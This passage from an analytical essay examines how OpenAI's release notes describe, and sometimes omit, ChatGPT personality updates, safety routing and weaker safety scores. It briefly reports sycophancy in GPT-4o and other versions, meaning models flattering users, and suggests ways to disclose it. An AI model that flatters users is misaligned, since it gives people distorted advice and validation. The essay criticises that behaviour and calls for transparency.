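OpenAI hasn't disclosed a known fault in the version it was releasing for any of the 14 updates in the table. It came closest in the August 15, 2025 note, where it acknowledged that it was still learning how to make models warm without making them sycophantic, but that is a general difficulty. Some later notes mention practical restrictions. For example, the May 28, 2026 update removed canvas, a separate writing and coding space, and according to the October 2026 note, the Pro reasoning option doesn't support the new interactive answers.

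The difference might exist because a missing function is easier to describe than a flaw in someone's manner. But "users may notice longer responses" is a comment on style, and OpenAI has also warned people about the intonation of a voice, which is just as hard to describe.

OpenAI may have left limitations out of some release notes because it didn't yet know about them. For example, it may have learned only from users that GPT-5.3 Instant overused teaser phrases, which it fixed 13 days after launch. But it did know about GPT-5.1 Instant's lower scores on emotional reliance and mental health, because it published them in the system card addendum on launch day, and it still left them out of the release note.

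OpenAI could reasonably say that the addendum was the right place for GPT-5.1's weaknesses, because GPT-5.1 was a major launch with its own system card. But the promise was about incremental updates, and small retunings usually don't get a system card. OpenAI published test scores for the May and June 2026 versions of GPT-5.5 Instant in the August system card for the models that replaced them. It also published the scores for GPT-5's warmer August 2025 version after replacing it, though it had not yet built the tests when it launched the model.

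### Where to look

OpenAI describes personality updates in at least two sets of release notes, as well as in blog posts, system cards and posts on X. The August 6, 2026 update is one example.

| Place | What readers could learn about the August 6 update |
|---|---|
| Model Release Notes | Nothing, as of August 22 |
| ChatGPT release notes | More reliable facts, more focused answers and a new slider for paying users |
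| Blog post | Examples of old and new answers, and results on factual errors |
| System card | Safety scores, including Sol's lower self-harm score |

The note left out favorable results as well as unfavorable ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a drop of about 62% in factual errors with Luna, as well as the 68% drop with Sol. OpenAI had good reason to advertise these results, so it probably didn't keep the note short just to hide Sol's self-harm score. Still, a user who read only the note would not have known that the score had fallen.

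The Model Release Notes would seem to be the obvious place to look up a change to a model. But of the 13 updates in the table that OpenAI had released by August 22, 2026, the page lacked six:

- the warmer GPT-5 of August 15, 2025
- GPT-5.1
- GPT-5.2
- GPT-5.5 Instant, when it became the default in May 2026
- the June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant
- the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, with Luna as the new default for Free and Go users.

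This list includes both of the updates that OpenAI had promoted as warmer. OpenAI recorded GPT-5.1's retirement in March 2026 on the page, but not its release.

OpenAI was still updating the page, adding an entry on August 18 about a revision of the Model Spec, but it had no entry for the August 6 model update. Four of the six omissions were already there when OpenAI updated the page in mid-June, and it still hadn't filled them in two months later. The page also lacks uncontroversial updates, so there is no obvious pattern of hiding bad news. It looks more like OpenAI publishes the same kind of information in two places and doesn't check that they match. The two pages also gave different dates for GPT-4.5's retirement, June 26 and June 27.

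The ChatGPT release notes are the better source for changes in tone because they contain all 14 updates. However, the o4-mini rollback appears only in the Model Release Notes.

News of a change sometimes appears on X before it appears on either page. In late April 2025, OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin posted that the company had just changed GPT-4o to reduce its flattery. The Model Release Notes have no separate entry for that change, which was an edit to the system prompt. But most ChatGPT users don't follow OpenAI's staff, and a post is hard to find a year later.

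By late October 2026, OpenAI also had a combined page for ChatGPT, Codex and the API. *Шығарылым жазбалары*, the page's Kazakh edition, has a single note on GPT-6.1 Terra that covers ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. Each entry names the product, and most are labelled to show whether a feature is generally available or being retired. The Filipino edition, in which OpenAI announced the retirement of its older voice modes in November, uses the same format. Both editions mix translated entries with English ones.

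With a single list, OpenAI would find it harder to record a model's retirement without also recording its launch. But small changes could be harder to notice. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published 16 entries in the ChatGPT release notes alone, on subjects from meeting notes to a $500 subscription. A two-sentence note about tone would be easy to miss among them. OpenAI could label changes in model behavior so that interested readers could find them without reading about payment methods and plugins.

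OpenAI also still publishes blog posts for big launches. Its post for the October 2026 change is titled "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone", and the short summary also promotes speed, visuals and interactive answers.

### When OpenAI told users about safety routing

Users can also get a different personality even if the model they chose hasn't been updated, because ChatGPT can send a sensitive message to another model. In 2025, OpenAI began using GPT-5's router to do this for conversations with signs of acute distress.

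OpenAI published release notes on ten days in September 2025, covering changes as minor as moving the personalization settings to a different menu. None of them mentioned using the router to direct sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models. This first appeared in the release notes on October 3, when OpenAI wrote that it had "been using" the router this way. The company said it had shared this in a recent blog post, but someone who relied on the release notes would have learned of it only after it had started.

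OpenAI was changing the arrangement by then. Sensitive conversations would now go to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or any model that didn't reason at length, including GPT-4o. So subscribers who had asked for GPT-4o back because they liked its manner could get a reply from GPT-5 when they were most upset.

According to the October note, ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". OpenAI didn't mention an automatic notice, so users had to suspect a switch before they could find out about it.

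OpenAI can explain such switches in its release notes in general terms, without revealing exactly what triggers them. There are reasons not to show a notice in the middle of a crisis. A frightened person who sees that ChatGPT has moved them to another model might feel judged or dismissed, and some people, including those the switch was meant to help, would learn to rephrase their messages to avoid it. But these reasons don't justify leaving the practice out of the release notes.

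OpenAI explained age prediction, which tries to identify users under 18, much better than safety routing. When it introduced age prediction in January 2026, it listed several of the signals involved, such as account age and the times of day when someone is active. It also told adults how to check whether ChatGPT had applied the teenage safeguards to them and how to prove their age. The notes on safety routing give one example of a trigger, acute distress, and no instructions for correcting a mistake.

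Later release notes were less clear about safety switching. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users to a reasoning model for harder questions, but didn't say whether safety switching would continue for them. When it ended most automatic switching for Plus and Pro users in September 2026, it said ChatGPT could still switch "for safety purposes", but didn't say which model would answer or what would count as a safety purpose.

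### How precisely can anyone describe a tone?

OpenAI was right in 2024 that changes in a model's behavior are hard to describe. "More natural" means different things to someone who wants company and someone who wants a recipe. ChatGPT also adjusts its tone to the conversation, the user's settings and what it remembers about the user, so a statement that is true on average may be wrong for a particular person. In March 2026, OpenAI described tone, relevance and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don’t always show up in benchmarks".

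Detailed release notes can also make user feedback harder to interpret. If OpenAI announces that ChatGPT is warmer, some users will notice warmth they would otherwise have missed.

Examples avoid much of the difficulty of describing tone. "Reduces teaser-style phrasing" is vague, but users can easily recognize "You’ll never believe…". OpenAI already writes pairs of old and new answers for some of its blog posts, such as the one about cycling across San Francisco. It could put one pair in each release note, preferably from a conversation where the new tone might cause problems. For example, two replies to a bad business plan would help users see a change in sycophancy.

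A dated record is useful to researchers, doctors and courts as well as ordinary users. The New York Times didn't sort the mental health crises it found by model version. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular version made such crises more likely needs to know when OpenAI changed the model, which users had that version and what was different, and can't rely on a list that omits six of 13 updates.

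Release notes that explain the aim of a change also make feedback more useful. OpenAI ended its April 2025 note by saying it hoped users would agree that GPT-4o felt more intuitive and effective. Users could say whether they liked the update, but they had little idea what OpenAI intended, so they couldn't tell the company whether it had gone too far.

A note doesn't have to be long to cover the main points. For GPT-5.1 Instant, OpenAI could have written something like this invented example:

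> GPT-5.1 Instant is warmer by default and may reassure you before it gives advice. In test conversations designed to be difficult, its responses broke our policy on emotional reliance in 5.5% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the model it replaces. We are investigating the difference. These rates don't reflect everyday use. If you prefer a cooler style, you can choose Efficient under Personalization.

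OpenAI had all of that information on launch day. The note would have been awkward to publish next to an announcement that promoted the model's warmth, and some readers would have mistaken 5.5% for an everyday failure rate despite the warning. But users could have decided whether they wanted the warmer style knowing what OpenAI knew about it.

Even in a note like this, OpenAI can't warn people about a fault it hasn't recognized. In April 2025, it had no sycophancy score to publish for HH, but it could have written that some of its expert testers found the new model slightly off. Users who felt the same that weekend would then have known that people inside OpenAI had noticed it too.
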